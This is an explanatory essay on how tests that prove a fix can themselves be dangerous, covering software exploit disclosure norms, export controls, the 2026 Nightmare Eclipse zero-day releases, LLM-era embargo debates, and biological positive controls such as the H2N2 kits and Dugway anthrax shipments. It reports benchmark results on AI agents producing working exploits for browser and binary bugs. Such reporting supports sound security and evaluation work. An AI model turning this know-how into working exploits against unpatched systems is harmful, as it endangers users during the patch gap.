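# When the Proof That a Problem Is Fixed Is Itself Dangerous

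## Why testing a fix can require the dangerous thing

Engineers and scientists often check a safeguard by exposing it to the thing it should stop. A programmer who has fixed a bug feeds the program the input that used to break it. A hospital laboratory runs its virus test on material that carries the virus's genetic sequence, to check that the test detects it. A chemist heats a small amount of a reacting mixture until it runs out of control, to learn what a full-size plant would have to withstand. A *verification artifact* is the code, sample or demonstration that shows that a problem exists or that a fix has removed it.

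Most verification artifacts could be published safely, but a few contain the thing the fix is meant to stop, such as code that breaks into a computer or a sample with a live pathogen in it. Security researchers, biologists and chemists have each developed practices for handling them. AI models now face the same problem when they repair code, because the right test is sometimes also an attack. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents, AI models that edit and run code largely by themselves, generate tests while they repair a program and use the results to revise the repair.

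### A test has to fail first

Suppose a web form asks for the visitor's age. The programmer assumed everyone would fill in the field, so the program converts whatever text arrives to a number. If the field is empty, the conversion fails and the program crashes. The programmer adds a line or two of code to show a message and skip the conversion when the field is empty, then writes a short test to check the fix.

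```
def test_empty_age():
    page = submit_form(age="")
    assert page.message == "Please enter your age"
```

The second line submits the form with the age field empty, and the third checks that the message appears. The test fails on the old version because the program crashes, and passes on the repaired version because the message appears. This is a *reproduction test*, and programmers call the change in its result fail-to-pass. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Understanding Bug-Reproducing Tests*, quote the advice for contributors to Black, a tool for formatting Python code: "Run it first to confirm it fails, then fix the bug".

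Passing a test supports a repair only to the extent that the test would have failed without it. Suppose the programmer had mistakenly submitted the form with an age of 30 and checked only that it didn't crash. That test passes on both the repaired program and the broken one. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance of a pass if the repair works, divided by the chance of a pass if the bug is still there. For the mistaken test the two chances are equal, so the ratio is one and the programmer learns nothing from the pass. Wu and colleagues note that the fail-to-pass condition, which requires a test to fail before the repair and pass after it, filters out such tests.

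Reading the test is no substitute for running it. *StatePortal* (2026), a paper on testing interactive software, treats fail-to-pass as a property that a test has relative to two particular versions of a program, and one that developers find out by executing the test on both. Somebody therefore has to run the failing case against the broken program. (The same run sorts out the pass-to-pass tests, which succeed on both versions and guard against a repair that breaks something else.)

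Some systems, such as the one in *The History Is the Detector* (2026), apply a patch, confirm that the attack code no longer works, then remove the patch and confirm that the attack works again. Without that last step, a patch that broke the program would look like a success, since an attack also fails on a program that no longer starts. *P2Patch* (2026) addresses the same problem by using three verdicts, "reproduced", "blocked" and "inconclusive", and counting any timeout or failed build as inconclusive. However, *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) found that some tests that fail before a fix and pass after it also accept wrong fixes.

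### One changed fact

Now suppose the program, the repair and the test stay the same, but an empty age field gives whoever submitted it control of the machine instead of crashing the program. Real forms rarely fail this way, but the example makes the effect on the test easy to see.

The bug is now a *vulnerability*. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the reporting of such flaws, defines the term in *Vulnerability* as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten. The repair is now a security *patch*, a change to the code that removes the vulnerability. The second line of the test, unchanged, is now an *exploit*, code that uses a vulnerability to get the exploit's author something they should not have.

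That line does nothing on the repaired copy, but it gives an attacker control of the machine on every copy that still runs the old version. In this example, nobody can make the line safe and keep the test, because the test is useful only if it fails on the unrepaired program, and failing there means the attack succeeds.

As good practice, developers usually keep reproduction tests in the project's test suite so that they notice if an old bug returns. In an open-source project the suite is public, so a test that reproduces a vulnerability also spreads the attack. Hora and Fraser collected 642 reproduction tests from ten popular Python projects by searching for names and comments that mention a bug or regression together with its number in the project's tracker. Such labels help later developers, but a label on a test for a vulnerability would also help attackers find the attack during the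 *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed.

People who check security patches often lack exploits to test them with. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, describes a common way to validate a patch, which is to build the patched program, run the known exploit against it, and accept the patch if the exploit no longer works. The survey lists the scarcity of exploits as an obstacle to this method, whereas people who repair ordinary bugs often have enough tests.

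### From crash to exploit

The age field example left out much of the work of exploiting a real program. An input that crashes a real program shows that something has gone wrong inside it, but the initial damage may be only a few bytes written in the wrong place. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents' ability to carry out attacks, describes exploitation as a progression from a small flaw of that kind, through growing control over memory and privileges, to a concrete result such as reading files or running code without permission.

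*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the progression into five tiers for bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. At the first tier, an input only reaches the faulty code, and at the second it triggers the bug. The third tier gives an attacker limited control inside the engine's protective boundary, the fourth extends that control past the boundary, and the fifth lets the attacker redirect the program and run code of their choosing. An input qualifies for the second tier if the vulnerable and fixed versions respond to it differently. This is the same as the fail-to-pass condition, so a reproduction test for one of these bugs can stop at the second tier, well short of a working attack.

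How close a crash is to a working exploit depends on who is trying to exploit the bug. When Lee and Brumley ran their benchmark in the spring of 2026, the eight publicly available AI models routinely produced crashes, but only one of them ran its own code, on one bug out of 41. An unreleased Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, did so on 18. *CyberBinGym* (2026), from November, reports results on 22 tasks that at least one AI agent had exploited. OpenAI's Codex produced a working exploit on 20 of them and stopped at a crash on two. Claude produced six exploits and stopped at a crash on 13 tasks, while Kimi produced none and stopped at a crash on 17. These are not general success rates, because the tasks were limited to ones an agent had already exploited. Still, some agents exploited bugs on which others stopped at a crash, so the same crash input may be more dangerous with some users than with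 others.

Some vulnerabilities have no less dangerous effect to test for. If a program fails to check whether a user has permission to open a file, for example, nothing crashes. *P2Patch*, which covers flaws of this type, accepts a demonstration only if it enters through a real part of the product and shows the security effect itself. For a missing permission check, that means someone has to open the forbidden file, so the test comes close to being the attack.

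The usual name for code anywhere in this range is *proof of concept*, or PoC. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a PoC as an actual example of how to attack the flaw, which leaves open how finished the example is. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, reports interviews with 16 people who write PoCs. Their definitions ranged from a simple crash to a fully weaponized tool, and one developer recognised only automated code that anyone could run with the same result.

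The software industry's severity ratings make finer distinctions between kinds of exploit code. In the older grades of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* reproduces, "proof-of-concept" code may need substantial modification by a skilled attacker, while "functional" code works in most situations where the vulnerability exists. Code in the "high" grade works every time or spreads by itself, as a worm does. Official guidance advises researchers to stay near the low end of this scale. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide by American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, tells suppliers to limit researchers' exploitation to the minimum needed to confirm the flaw.

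### Positive controls and failure demonstrations

Biologists apply the same logic to tests for disease. A negative result means little if nobody knows whether the test can give a positive one, so laboratories run a *positive control*, a sample known to contain the target. By default, US federal rules require laboratories to run a positive and a negative control each day they run a yes-or-no test on patients' samples, according to the text reproduced by the Wadsworth Center (2021), New York State's public health laboratory.

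The obvious positive control for a virus test is the virus itself, which a laboratory may be unable to get or unwilling to keep. In January 2020, 38 expert laboratories in Europe had already set up a test for the new coronavirus, while the continent still had no known cases and presumably no patient samples. *Laboratory readiness and response for novel coronavirus (2019-nCoV) in expert laboratories* reports that three of the 38 had started without a positive control. The controls that laboratories named were synthetic genetic material and RNA from the related SARS virus.

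Synthetic genes of this sort are a *surrogate*, a harmless substitute tested in place of the dangerous thing. A surrogate can check only the steps in which it behaves as the real thing would. Bare RNA does not survive the early steps, in which a laboratory extracts genetic material from a sample, so it can check only the later ones. *Armored RNA technology as a clinical diagnostics tool for future pandemic preparedness* describes a protected form that survives the early steps too, so organisers can check a laboratory's whole procedure without sending it anything infectious.

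The counterpart in chemistry is a *failure demonstration*, in which chemists let a reaction run away, producing heat faster than the cooling removes it, and measure what happens. Doing this in the actual plant could cause the accident the test is meant to help prevent. *Chemical reactor safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for its own specialists, warns that an unknown reaction in a full-size vessel may overwhelm the protection around it. Chemists have therefore devised small-scale tests, from basic heating to sophisticated simulations of the plant, though HSE adds that no single test supplies all the data.

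### What makes an artifact dangerous

How dangerous an artifact is depends on whether other people remain unprotected, how much more work it would take to cause real harm with it, and whether it can be copied. Much of the reasoning behind these factors comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), which examines when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders.

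Software differs most from other fields in how quickly a fix can protect people. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and that it then reaches many machines automatically or, on a website, takes effect at once. An exploit becomes less dangerous as patches spread, and once no vulnerable copies remain it is only a test, though that may take a long time. One developer whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed said, "A patch does not mean everyone is protected immediately."

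Human bodies can't be patched the way software can, and some viruses, including HIV, still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote. Physical objects are nearly as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A compound that decomposes violently when hot will always do so, so engineers have to adapt the plant that handles it.

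Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "sufficiency" for how much work remains between an artifact and real harm. Publications range from those that contain everything an attacker needs to those that take a large investment and much more knowledge to use. A crash input for V8 falls somewhere between these extremes, and a synthetic gene fragment that cannot infect anyone is far toward the safe end.

Copying takes an artifact out of its maker's control. Code can be copied perfectly and almost for free. One developer in Al Alsadi and colleagues' study had helped write a full exploit that ended up in the wrong hands and affected several organisations, after which he distanced himself from such work. A live virus copies itself, but only in suitable hosts or cells. A runaway reaction in a small vessel does real damage nearby and ends when the vessel cools, though the written procedure for it can spread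 as easily as code.

People can know all this and still disagree about what an AI model should do when someone asks it to test a security patch, the issue in the 2026 dispute over patch tests that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote. Some want the model to write the test, because a patch that nobody has tried against the bug might not fix it. Others want a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and outputs, to block exploits by default, with *trusted access* to a less restricted model for users the developer has vetted. Still others want the model to produce evidence that can't be used as an attack, much as a laboratory can check its virus test with synthetic genes.

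## How security researchers have treated proof-of-concept code

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s over whether to publish exploit code, and many of the resulting rules treat it differently from a written description of the same bug. A description can tell users which product is at risk and how to protect it. Code lets them test whether their copy is still vulnerable, but it also saves an attacker the work of turning the description into an attack.

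### Full disclosure and the worms of 2001

The charter of Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, invited detailed discussion of security holes and welcomed exploit programs along with patches and workarounds. Researchers called this practice *full disclosure*. Its supporters complained that vendors delayed acting on private reports or dismissed bugs as theoretical. Both are harder to do once anyone can run the attack. L0pht, a group of hackers in Boston, used the motto "Making the theoretical practical since 1992".

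*Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure*, an essay critical of the company, describes the code people posted as a mixture of working, crippled and broken exploits. According to the essay, an exploit often leaked to a wide private circle shortly before someone posted it to the list, so some attackers presumably had it already.

In 2001 a series of worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, gave vendors a strong argument against full disclosure. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) accused researchers of supplying "blueprints for building these weapons" and named Code Red, Nimda and three other worms. He objected to the instructions, not to disclosing that a bug existed. A history page at the University of Fribourg quotes his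 definition of information anarchy as "deliberately publishing explicit, step-by-step instructions for exploiting security vulnerabilities", without regard to how others might use them.

Culp's main evidence was that such instructions were already circulating widely for every vulnerability these worms used. That doesn't show that the worms' writers needed them. Microsoft had also released a patch for the flaw behind Code Red about a month before the worm spread, so the damage depended on unpatched machines as well as on published details. Crypto-Gram (2001), security writer Bruce Schneier's newsletter, placed the essay in an old debate between "bug secrecy" and full disclosure. Schneier's side argued that secrecy gives vendors little reason to fix flaws. Marc Maiffret, whose company had found the Code Red flaw, added that making bugs harder to publish would spare Microsoft some embarrassment.

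### Deadlines, and a separate delay for code

Some researchers had already begun working out a compromise. In 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report before the researcher went public. The same year CERT/CC began to publish vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It refused to publish exploits because it expected them to harm more people than they helped.

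In November 2001 Culp announced a coalition of companies that wanted to limit what researchers published. The coalition's 2003 guidelines asked researchers to withhold details useful to attackers for 30 days after a patch came out, a delay meant to cover the patch gap.

In what is now called *coordinated disclosure*, researchers report a bug privately and publish once a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. Microsoft called this "responsible disclosure" until 2010, when it changed the term to avoid implying that researchers who didn't comply were irresponsible, according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*.

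Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, has done much to make 90 days the usual disclosure deadline. Its public reports often include a PoC, so the deadline applies to code as well as description. In 2021 the team began keeping technical details private for 30 days after a patch if the vendor releases it within the 90 days. If the vendor misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details anyway, which pressures vendors to patch in time but puts unprotected users at some risk.

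The private mailing list on which Linux distributors share unfixed bugs has a much shorter limit of 14 days. For years, its rules also let a member who had shared an exploit with the list withhold it when the bug became public, but the member had to post it within seven days.

In an undated essay from JKU, a university in Linz, Austria, a defender argues for publishing complete exploits after such delays. The essay, *Disclosing Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Exploits for Vulnerabilities*, calls a full PoC an optimal test case for checking whether a system still has the bug. Input that only crashes a program is harder to test with, because crashes are less predictable than an exploit that reliably does something visible and harmless, such as writing a line to a log. Many people who build and harden systems can't write such an exploit from a description. The essay also notes that a failed PoC doesn't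 prove the bug is gone.

### International standards and GitHub's 2021 rules

Two international standards turned much of this practice into formal guidance. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, covers how vendors receive reports and publish advisories. ISO/IEC 30111, from 2013, covers the steps in between, including confirming the bug, developing a remedy and testing it. Both are written for vendors, so neither covers when an independent researcher should release a PoC.

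The standards nevertheless treat exploit code separately from the description of the bug. A vendor following ISO/IEC 30111 has to reproduce the bug and check the remedy, and a PoC is an obvious tool for both. The vendor then publishes an advisory, for which ISO/IEC 29147 lists elements such as the affected products, the impact and the remedy, but not exploit code. Researchers therefore usually send the code to the vendor, which publishes only the description.

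Code-hosting platforms had to decide how to handle exploits that researchers published. In March 2021, GitHub removed a proof-of-concept exploit for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, and attackers were breaking into unpatched servers at the time. Researchers objected to the removal because Microsoft owned GitHub, and GitHub asked for comments on a new policy.

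The policy GitHub adopted that June explicitly allows *dual-use* content, meaning material useful for both protection and harm, including research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It doesn't generally require researchers to wait for a patch or to post less than a working attack. GitHub can still restrict a project in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack uses the site itself to deliver the code. It usually does so by requiring visitors to log in. It removes content only as a last resort, and the owner can appeal. In effect, GitHub judges a PoC mainly by how people are using it on the platform, and hardly at all by how dangerous the code is.

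### Export controls and China's rules

Export law came to affect proof-of-concept work largely by accident. About 40 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2013 they added controls related to "intrusion software", aimed at sellers of government spyware. The definition covers software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective measures and that also extracts data, changes data, or alters a program's normal course so that it runs instructions from outside. Many working exploits fit that description. Input that only crashes a program generally doesn't, because it takes no data and runs no outside instructions.

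The controls covered products for generating, operating or delivering intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also covered the technology for developing it, including know-how, which was more troublesome for defenders. A researcher who privately explained to a foreign vendor how an exploit worked might therefore be exporting controlled technology, even though vendors had spent a decade asking for private reports. Publishing the same explanation needed no licence, because the arrangement exempts whatever is in the public domain.

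In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed its own version, which counted proprietary research on vulnerabilities and their exploitation as controlled technology. The department received hundreds of comments, most of them critical, and never put that version into force. A few months later HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with.

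The members corrected the text in December 2017 by exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. The first exemption covers reporting a vulnerability to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. It depends on the recipient and the purpose, not on how mature the exploit is. A researcher can explain a finished exploit to the vendor without a licence, but the exemption doesn't cover selling that knowledge to a foreign buyer who isn't involved in the fix. The United States put these changes into effect in 2022, together with a licence exception for many other cybersecurity exports.

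China's rules on managing vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, directly regulate the publication of vulnerability descriptions and tools, in separate clauses of Article 9. One clause bans publishing information about a vulnerability before the vendor has a patch, unless the publisher and vendor have assessed the need together and the authorities have reviewed it. Another bans publishing or providing programs and tools made specifically for exploiting vulnerabilities to endanger network security, and this ban still applies after a patch is released.

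How much ordinary PoC work the ban covers depends on how officials interpret its reference to endangering network security. A PoC for testing one's own servers would seem to be allowed, but an attacker could use the same file, and the text gives no technical test for telling a permitted PoC from a banned one. Article 9 also forbids giving unpublished vulnerability information to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's vendor. A researcher in China can therefore send a report to a foreign manufacturer but not to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC. Vendors must notify the Chinese industry ministry within two days of learning of a flaw. Microsoft has argued that this gives the Chinese state early access to vulnerabilities it could use in attacks.

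### What the people who write PoCs do

These rules leave many choices to whoever writes the code. Al Alsadi and colleagues recruited 16 interviewees through a registration form, conferences and personal recommendations, and required each to have written at least one PoC from start to finish. They were all men, from five continents. Most interviews lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Where possible, the researchers checked participants' accounts against public vulnerability records or had them demonstrate their code over a shared screen. The sample probably over-represents people who are comfortable talking about such work, and it is too small to show how common any habit is.

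The interviewees described several motives, often mixed. One said that a PoC proves its writer understands the vulnerability, and added, "Ego plays a role here." Another found weaponized code the most fun to write. Others talked about getting things fixed or about their careers, and one had sold PoCs but no longer did. The pride that makes someone finish a PoC properly also makes it more useful to an attacker, an awkward consequence that the researchers call "motivational ambivalence."

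The researchers interviewed limited the risk mostly by delaying release or restricting who saw the code. One published only when he knew of a patch and users had had a few months to install it. Another kept weaponized versions to himself for perhaps a year or two. A third sent complete code to his national coordination body, which he trusted, and wanted it to go no further. Some changed the code itself. One developer, for example, slowed down a demonstration so that it wouldn't crash the system he was testing.

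One developer described bugs to vendors but rarely gave them his "real" code, because he had heard of people whose submissions appeared online a few days later. Coordinated disclosure assumes that the code is safe with the vendor, but he withheld it from vendors to keep it from leaking. Without the code, a vendor may find it harder to reproduce the bug and test the patch.

Al Alsadi and colleagues conclude that vendors' responsiveness most influenced disclosure decisions. One interviewee said he reported a bug to Microsoft and received neither interest nor reward, so he decided to "throw that script on the web". A patch arrived three days later. If his account is right, he learned from Microsoft's response that publishing exploit code works better than reporting a bug.

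### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

A far larger quarrel with Microsoft began on 2 April 2026, when a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a *zero-day* (a vulnerability with no patch yet) in Microsoft Defender, Windows' built-in antivirus program. By mid-May the researcher had published five more Windows zero-days. The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more* reports that each came with working code on GitHub. By late May attackers had used the first three in real intrusions, while the other three had no patches and no confirmed attacks.

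Microsoft and the researcher disagree about what happened before the releases. Microsoft's late-May statement, *A shared responsibility* (2026), maintains that nobody had shared the details with the company beforehand. In *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, Simpson (2026) writes that the researcher claimed to have reported the vulnerabilities, with PoC code, before publishing them. The researcher also accused Microsoft of deleting their bug-reporting account, withholding reward payments and removing a credit from an advisory. A Microsoft spokesperson later told The Record that the company does not remove accounts from its reporting portal and could not confirm which account the researcher meant. The Record had noted in May that the details of the complaints were unverified.

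In the statement, Microsoft called it "never justifiable" to put PoC code for unpatched vulnerabilities into the hands of criminals, and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read that as a threat. On 1 June Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action" against people for conducting or publishing research. It reserved the right to work with the police when someone breaks the law and does real harm, and acknowledged that some of its dealings with researchers had "fallen short".

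Katie Moussouris, who designed Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, thought that publishing zero-days was not ideal. "Non-disclosure is far worse," she wrote, according to The Record, and she blamed vendors' threats for driving researchers to it. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, supports this with a survey from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration. About 60% of researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor, although 92% had taken part in some form of coordinated disclosure. The survey dates from 2016, well before AI models could find bugs, and what people say they might do is weaker evidence than what they have done. Still, some of the PoC developers whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed said they avoided certain work for legal reasons.

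Most of the deadline policies would not justify these releases even if the researcher's version is right. If Microsoft ignored a report, CERT/CC's practice would allow a public description after 45 days, and Project Zero's would allow technical details after 90. If Microsoft's version is right, no deadline started. Moussouris's point is about how vendors should respond to a release like this, and someone can accept it while thinking the release was wrong.

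The researcher's GitHub account was also deleted. *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026) attributes the deletion to Microsoft. Microsoft's May statement doesn't mention the account or say whether GitHub first tried the milder restrictions in its 2021 policy. The deletion revived the old objection to a vendor owning the site where researchers publish exploits for its products.

The releases continued, and by September there were ten. Burnel notes that they nearly always appeared within hours of Patch Tuesday, the day of Microsoft's regular monthly updates. That timing leaves the longest wait for the next scheduled patch. The tenth release got around the patch for the ninth. It showed that the fix was incomplete, which defenders of PoCs value, but it also released an exploit that anyone could use.

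That month the researcher identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of MSRC. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes him as a former employee of Microsoft Germany. By his account, as Burnel relates it, Microsoft told him in 2024 that he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a vulnerability with outsiders, and never gave him details. He said a Cologne court upheld his dismissal, and he presented the releases as a protest against it. He also said "it was never about the bounties", though withheld bounties had been among his complaints in the spring. Microsoft had not publicly responded to this account by mid-September. On 13 November, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) reported another Windows exploit.

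### Embargoes when AI finds the same bug

Coordinated disclosure works best when few people know about the bug. An *embargo*, the agreed period of secrecy before publication, then gives the vendor time to fix it while few attackers know about it. In the spring of 2026, open-source developers began to doubt that only a few people would know about a given bug, because many people were searching the same code with large language models (LLMs).

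Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, raised the problem on 28 April on oss-security, a public mailing list. He was tempted to assume that others could easily find any bug an LLM had found, and to stop handling such bugs in secret. His follow-up the next day, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), described a process "bursting at the seams". His projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the volume of reports was causing accidental leaks, and developers were pasting embargoed bugs into public AI services to get help with fixes. He thought making reports public on arrival would at least let more people help.

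Other maintainers had seen several groups find the same bug. Clemens Lang of Red Hat reported that independent groups using LLMs were sending duplicate reports while the first was still under embargo. Douglas Bagnall, a developer of the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that the project received more than one report for "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs. An attacker who found the same bug would not have reported it, which is why Jacob Bachmeyer argued that maintainers should refuse embargoes on LLM-found bugs if secrecy slows the patch.

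Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer, had already begun releasing fixes without waiting, after removing unneeded details from the notes that accompany them. He thought embargoes "now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same problem. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle said the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that look up internet addresses "seem to agree" with giving up on embargoes.

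Greg Dahlman replied that it matters how the bug was found. Many people could probably find a bug that turns up when someone runs a small model on a home computer, but they may not be able to find one that took a company tens of thousands of dollars in computing. Tarreau doubted this distinction, because a determined person can run a small model many times. Dahlman also pointed out that dropping an embargo does not produce fixes faster, and that treating every report as an emergency interrupts the people who write the fixes.

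Bagnall added that some coordination is worth keeping because LLMs also make it easier to build an exploit from a patch. The first project or distributor to release a patch may therefore expose users of all the others. Simultaneous patching now matters more, particularly for systems that take months to upgrade, though less for a desktop program that updates itself overnight. He suggested that different projects might reasonably follow different processes.

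Making bugs public can also discourage people from reporting them. One participant, posting as ROI AI, had reported about a dozen bugs to OpenStack and thought people were exaggerating the number of duplicates. The participant objected that the project had made a serious bug public, and would not have reported it had they known this would happen. If many reporters felt the same way, a project that abandoned embargoes would fix fewer bugs.

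Stanley did not abandon embargoes, but he said he would keep reminding colleagues to avoid them unless they were necessary, and to be careful about using public AI services on secret bugs. The evidence in the thread supports shortening embargoes more than ending them. Duplicates are common in some projects, but nobody in the thread had measured how often attackers find a bug during an embargo, or how many users a coordinated release protects.

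The thread was mostly about when to publish fixes and descriptions, but that decision also affects PoC code. Vulnerability reports often contain a PoC, so a project that makes each report public on arrival publishes the PoC before the patch unless someone removes it first. Tarreau's approach is to publish the patch without the explanation, which a capable model may still be able to reconstruct.

### Agreement and discretion

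Under nearly all of these norms after Bugtraq, the people who can fix a bug should get the PoC early and privately. Even the Wassenaar exemption and China's rules, which otherwise have little in common, allow reports to the vendor. There is also wide support for withholding code from the public until users have had a chance to patch, although CERT/CC's refusal to publish exploits and China's ban on attack tools still apply after that.

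The researcher largely decides how long that wait is. The practices above include waits of seven days, 30 days and two years, each intended as a precaution. Few of the rules specify how finished a PoC may be, so code that only causes a crash is often treated the same as a working attack. There is also no agreement on what a researcher may do when a vendor doesn't answer, or on who else should see the code early. An administrator, for example, has a good reason to want the PoC if she needs to test a patch on her own servers, but she isn't responsible for fixing the product.

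Disclosure policies fit reproduction tests poorly because they mostly deal with reports and advisories, while an open-source developer may publish a test just by adding it to the project along with the patch. Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, tells developers to keep a test that would reveal a serious security bug out of the public code until the fixed version has reached users.

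## Positive controls in biology and failure demonstrations in chemistry

Mozilla can publish a sensitive test once enough people have the repaired browser. A laboratory that stores or ships a live pathogen usually can't make it safer by waiting, and a chemist who needs to know how a reaction fails has to make it fail somewhere. Biologists and chemists have therefore relied more than programmers on containment, licences and harmless substitutes. Two American incidents show how material used to check a test can become the hazard.

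### The influenza kits of 2004–05

American medical laboratories must regularly show that they can identify what is in a sample. In *proficiency testing*, an outside programme sends them specimens that resemble patients' samples and scores their answers. The contractors who make these specimens usually choose low-risk organisms, according to *Questions and Answers About the Influenza A (H2N2) Panels* from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

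Between October 2004 and March 2005, four programmes sent out kits containing live H2N2 influenza samples prepared by Meridian Bioscience, an Ohio contractor. H2N2 caused the pandemic of 1957–58 but had not circulated since 1968, so most people had little or no immunity to it. The kits went to 4,614 laboratories in 18 countries, mostly in the United States, according to the corrected count in *All H2N2 flu virus samples destroyed, CDC says* (2005), a report by CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service.

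CDC's chart of causes, *Distribution of a Non-Circulating, Human Influenza Virus (H2N2) for Proficiency Testing*, traces the choice of strain back to complaints about the kits. In 1999, one manufacturer's influenza test gave false negatives on the proficiency samples. In December 2000 that manufacturer gave Meridian an H2N2 strain, which Meridian stored in a freezer under the label "A100". Another manufacturer's customers complained of bad results in 2003, and in July 2004 that manufacturer wrote to them that the proficiency samples were flawed. In August 2004 Meridian evaluated the stored strain as a replacement for its usual one, an H3N2 virus, and began production about three weeks later. The chart doesn't give a motive, but the sequence suggests that the pandemic virus got into the kits because Meridian wanted a positive control that commercial tests would detect more reliably.

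No rule prohibited this. Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and the guidance put H2N2 at level 2, along with ordinary seasonal influenza. Meridian's procedures didn't require staff to tell their supervisors about a change of strain. The College of American Pathologists, which ran the largest of the programmes, asked Meridian in September and October which influenza virus was in the kit, and Meridian answered H3N2, as in earlier years.

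The laboratories were unlikely to notice either. CIDRAP explains that they only had to report whether a sample contained influenza and whether it was type A or B, so a laboratory could pass the test without learning that it had handled a pandemic strain. In February 2005, material from a kit accidentally contaminated a patient's lung specimen in British Columbia. Canadian scientists examined the virus more closely in March and found what looked like a human case of H2N2, which they traced to the kit in early April.

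On 12 April the World Health Organization (WHO) asked laboratories to destroy the samples. Most did so within days, but CIDRAP's *Some H2N2 virus samples lost in transit* reported that a few samples had gone missing, and the last ones outside the United States were found at Beirut airport. By 3 May the programmes had written confirmation that every sample was gone. CDC's *Destruction of influenza A (H2N2) proficiency testing samples* (2005) reports no confirmed illness linked to them. Careful handling probably helped. CDC also thought that repeated growth in laboratories might have weakened the virus, though nobody had studied this strain's ability to infect people.

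CDC and the National Institutes of Health responded by recommending level 3 precautions for H2N2, with extra respiratory protection for workers. CDC's review also recommended that kit makers verify what is in a sample before shipping it, that CDC review the choice of strains, and that programmes use inactivated virus "where technically reasonable" (Hearn, 2005, *Proficiency Testing for Infectious Disease Agents*).

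Tighter legal control could have slowed the response to a real pandemic. The US government restricts certain dangerous organisms and toxins, called *select agents*, to registered laboratories. In 2002 an expert group advised against adding potential pandemic influenza strains to the list, partly because registration and prior approval of shipments might cause such delays. Security researchers face a similar choice when they decide how many defenders should receive an exploit early.

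### Dugway's anthrax samples

Inactivated material, which CDC had recommended for influenza kits, failed in a different way at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. On 22 May 2015 a private company told CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in a shipment of supposedly dead ones. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 batches of inactivated spores since 2004, tested each for surviving spores and issued each a "death certificate". Staff retested the 33 batches still in stock by a new CDC method and found small numbers of live spores in 17. Samples from those 17 batches had gone to 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The US Government Accountability Office's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) counts 575 shipments.

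Many of these samples were positive controls. Defence laboratories were developing tests to detect anthrax in the field, and they couldn't send out live spores to check the tests. Sosin (2015), in *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Shipments*, explained to Congress that Dugway used radiation because it kills the cells without altering their structure. Chemical sterilisation would have made them poor controls, because it would have changed their structure so much that a simple test for intact cells would have missed them.

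A control therefore has to resemble the dangerous organism in whatever the test measures. This limits how thoroughly a laboratory can destroy the organism to make the control, and makes checking for survivors more important. The Army's investigators pointed out that a laboratory can guarantee a batch is dead only by testing all of it, which uses up the batch.

A smaller sample is more likely to miss live spores. If a laboratory tests a fraction *f* of a well-mixed batch containing *k* live spores, the chance that its sample contains none of them is about (1 − *f*)^*k*. If the batch contains ten live spores and the laboratory tests a twentieth of it, the laboratory will miss all ten about 60% of the time, even if its method detects every live spore in the sample. If it tests a quarter, it will still miss all ten about 6% of the time.

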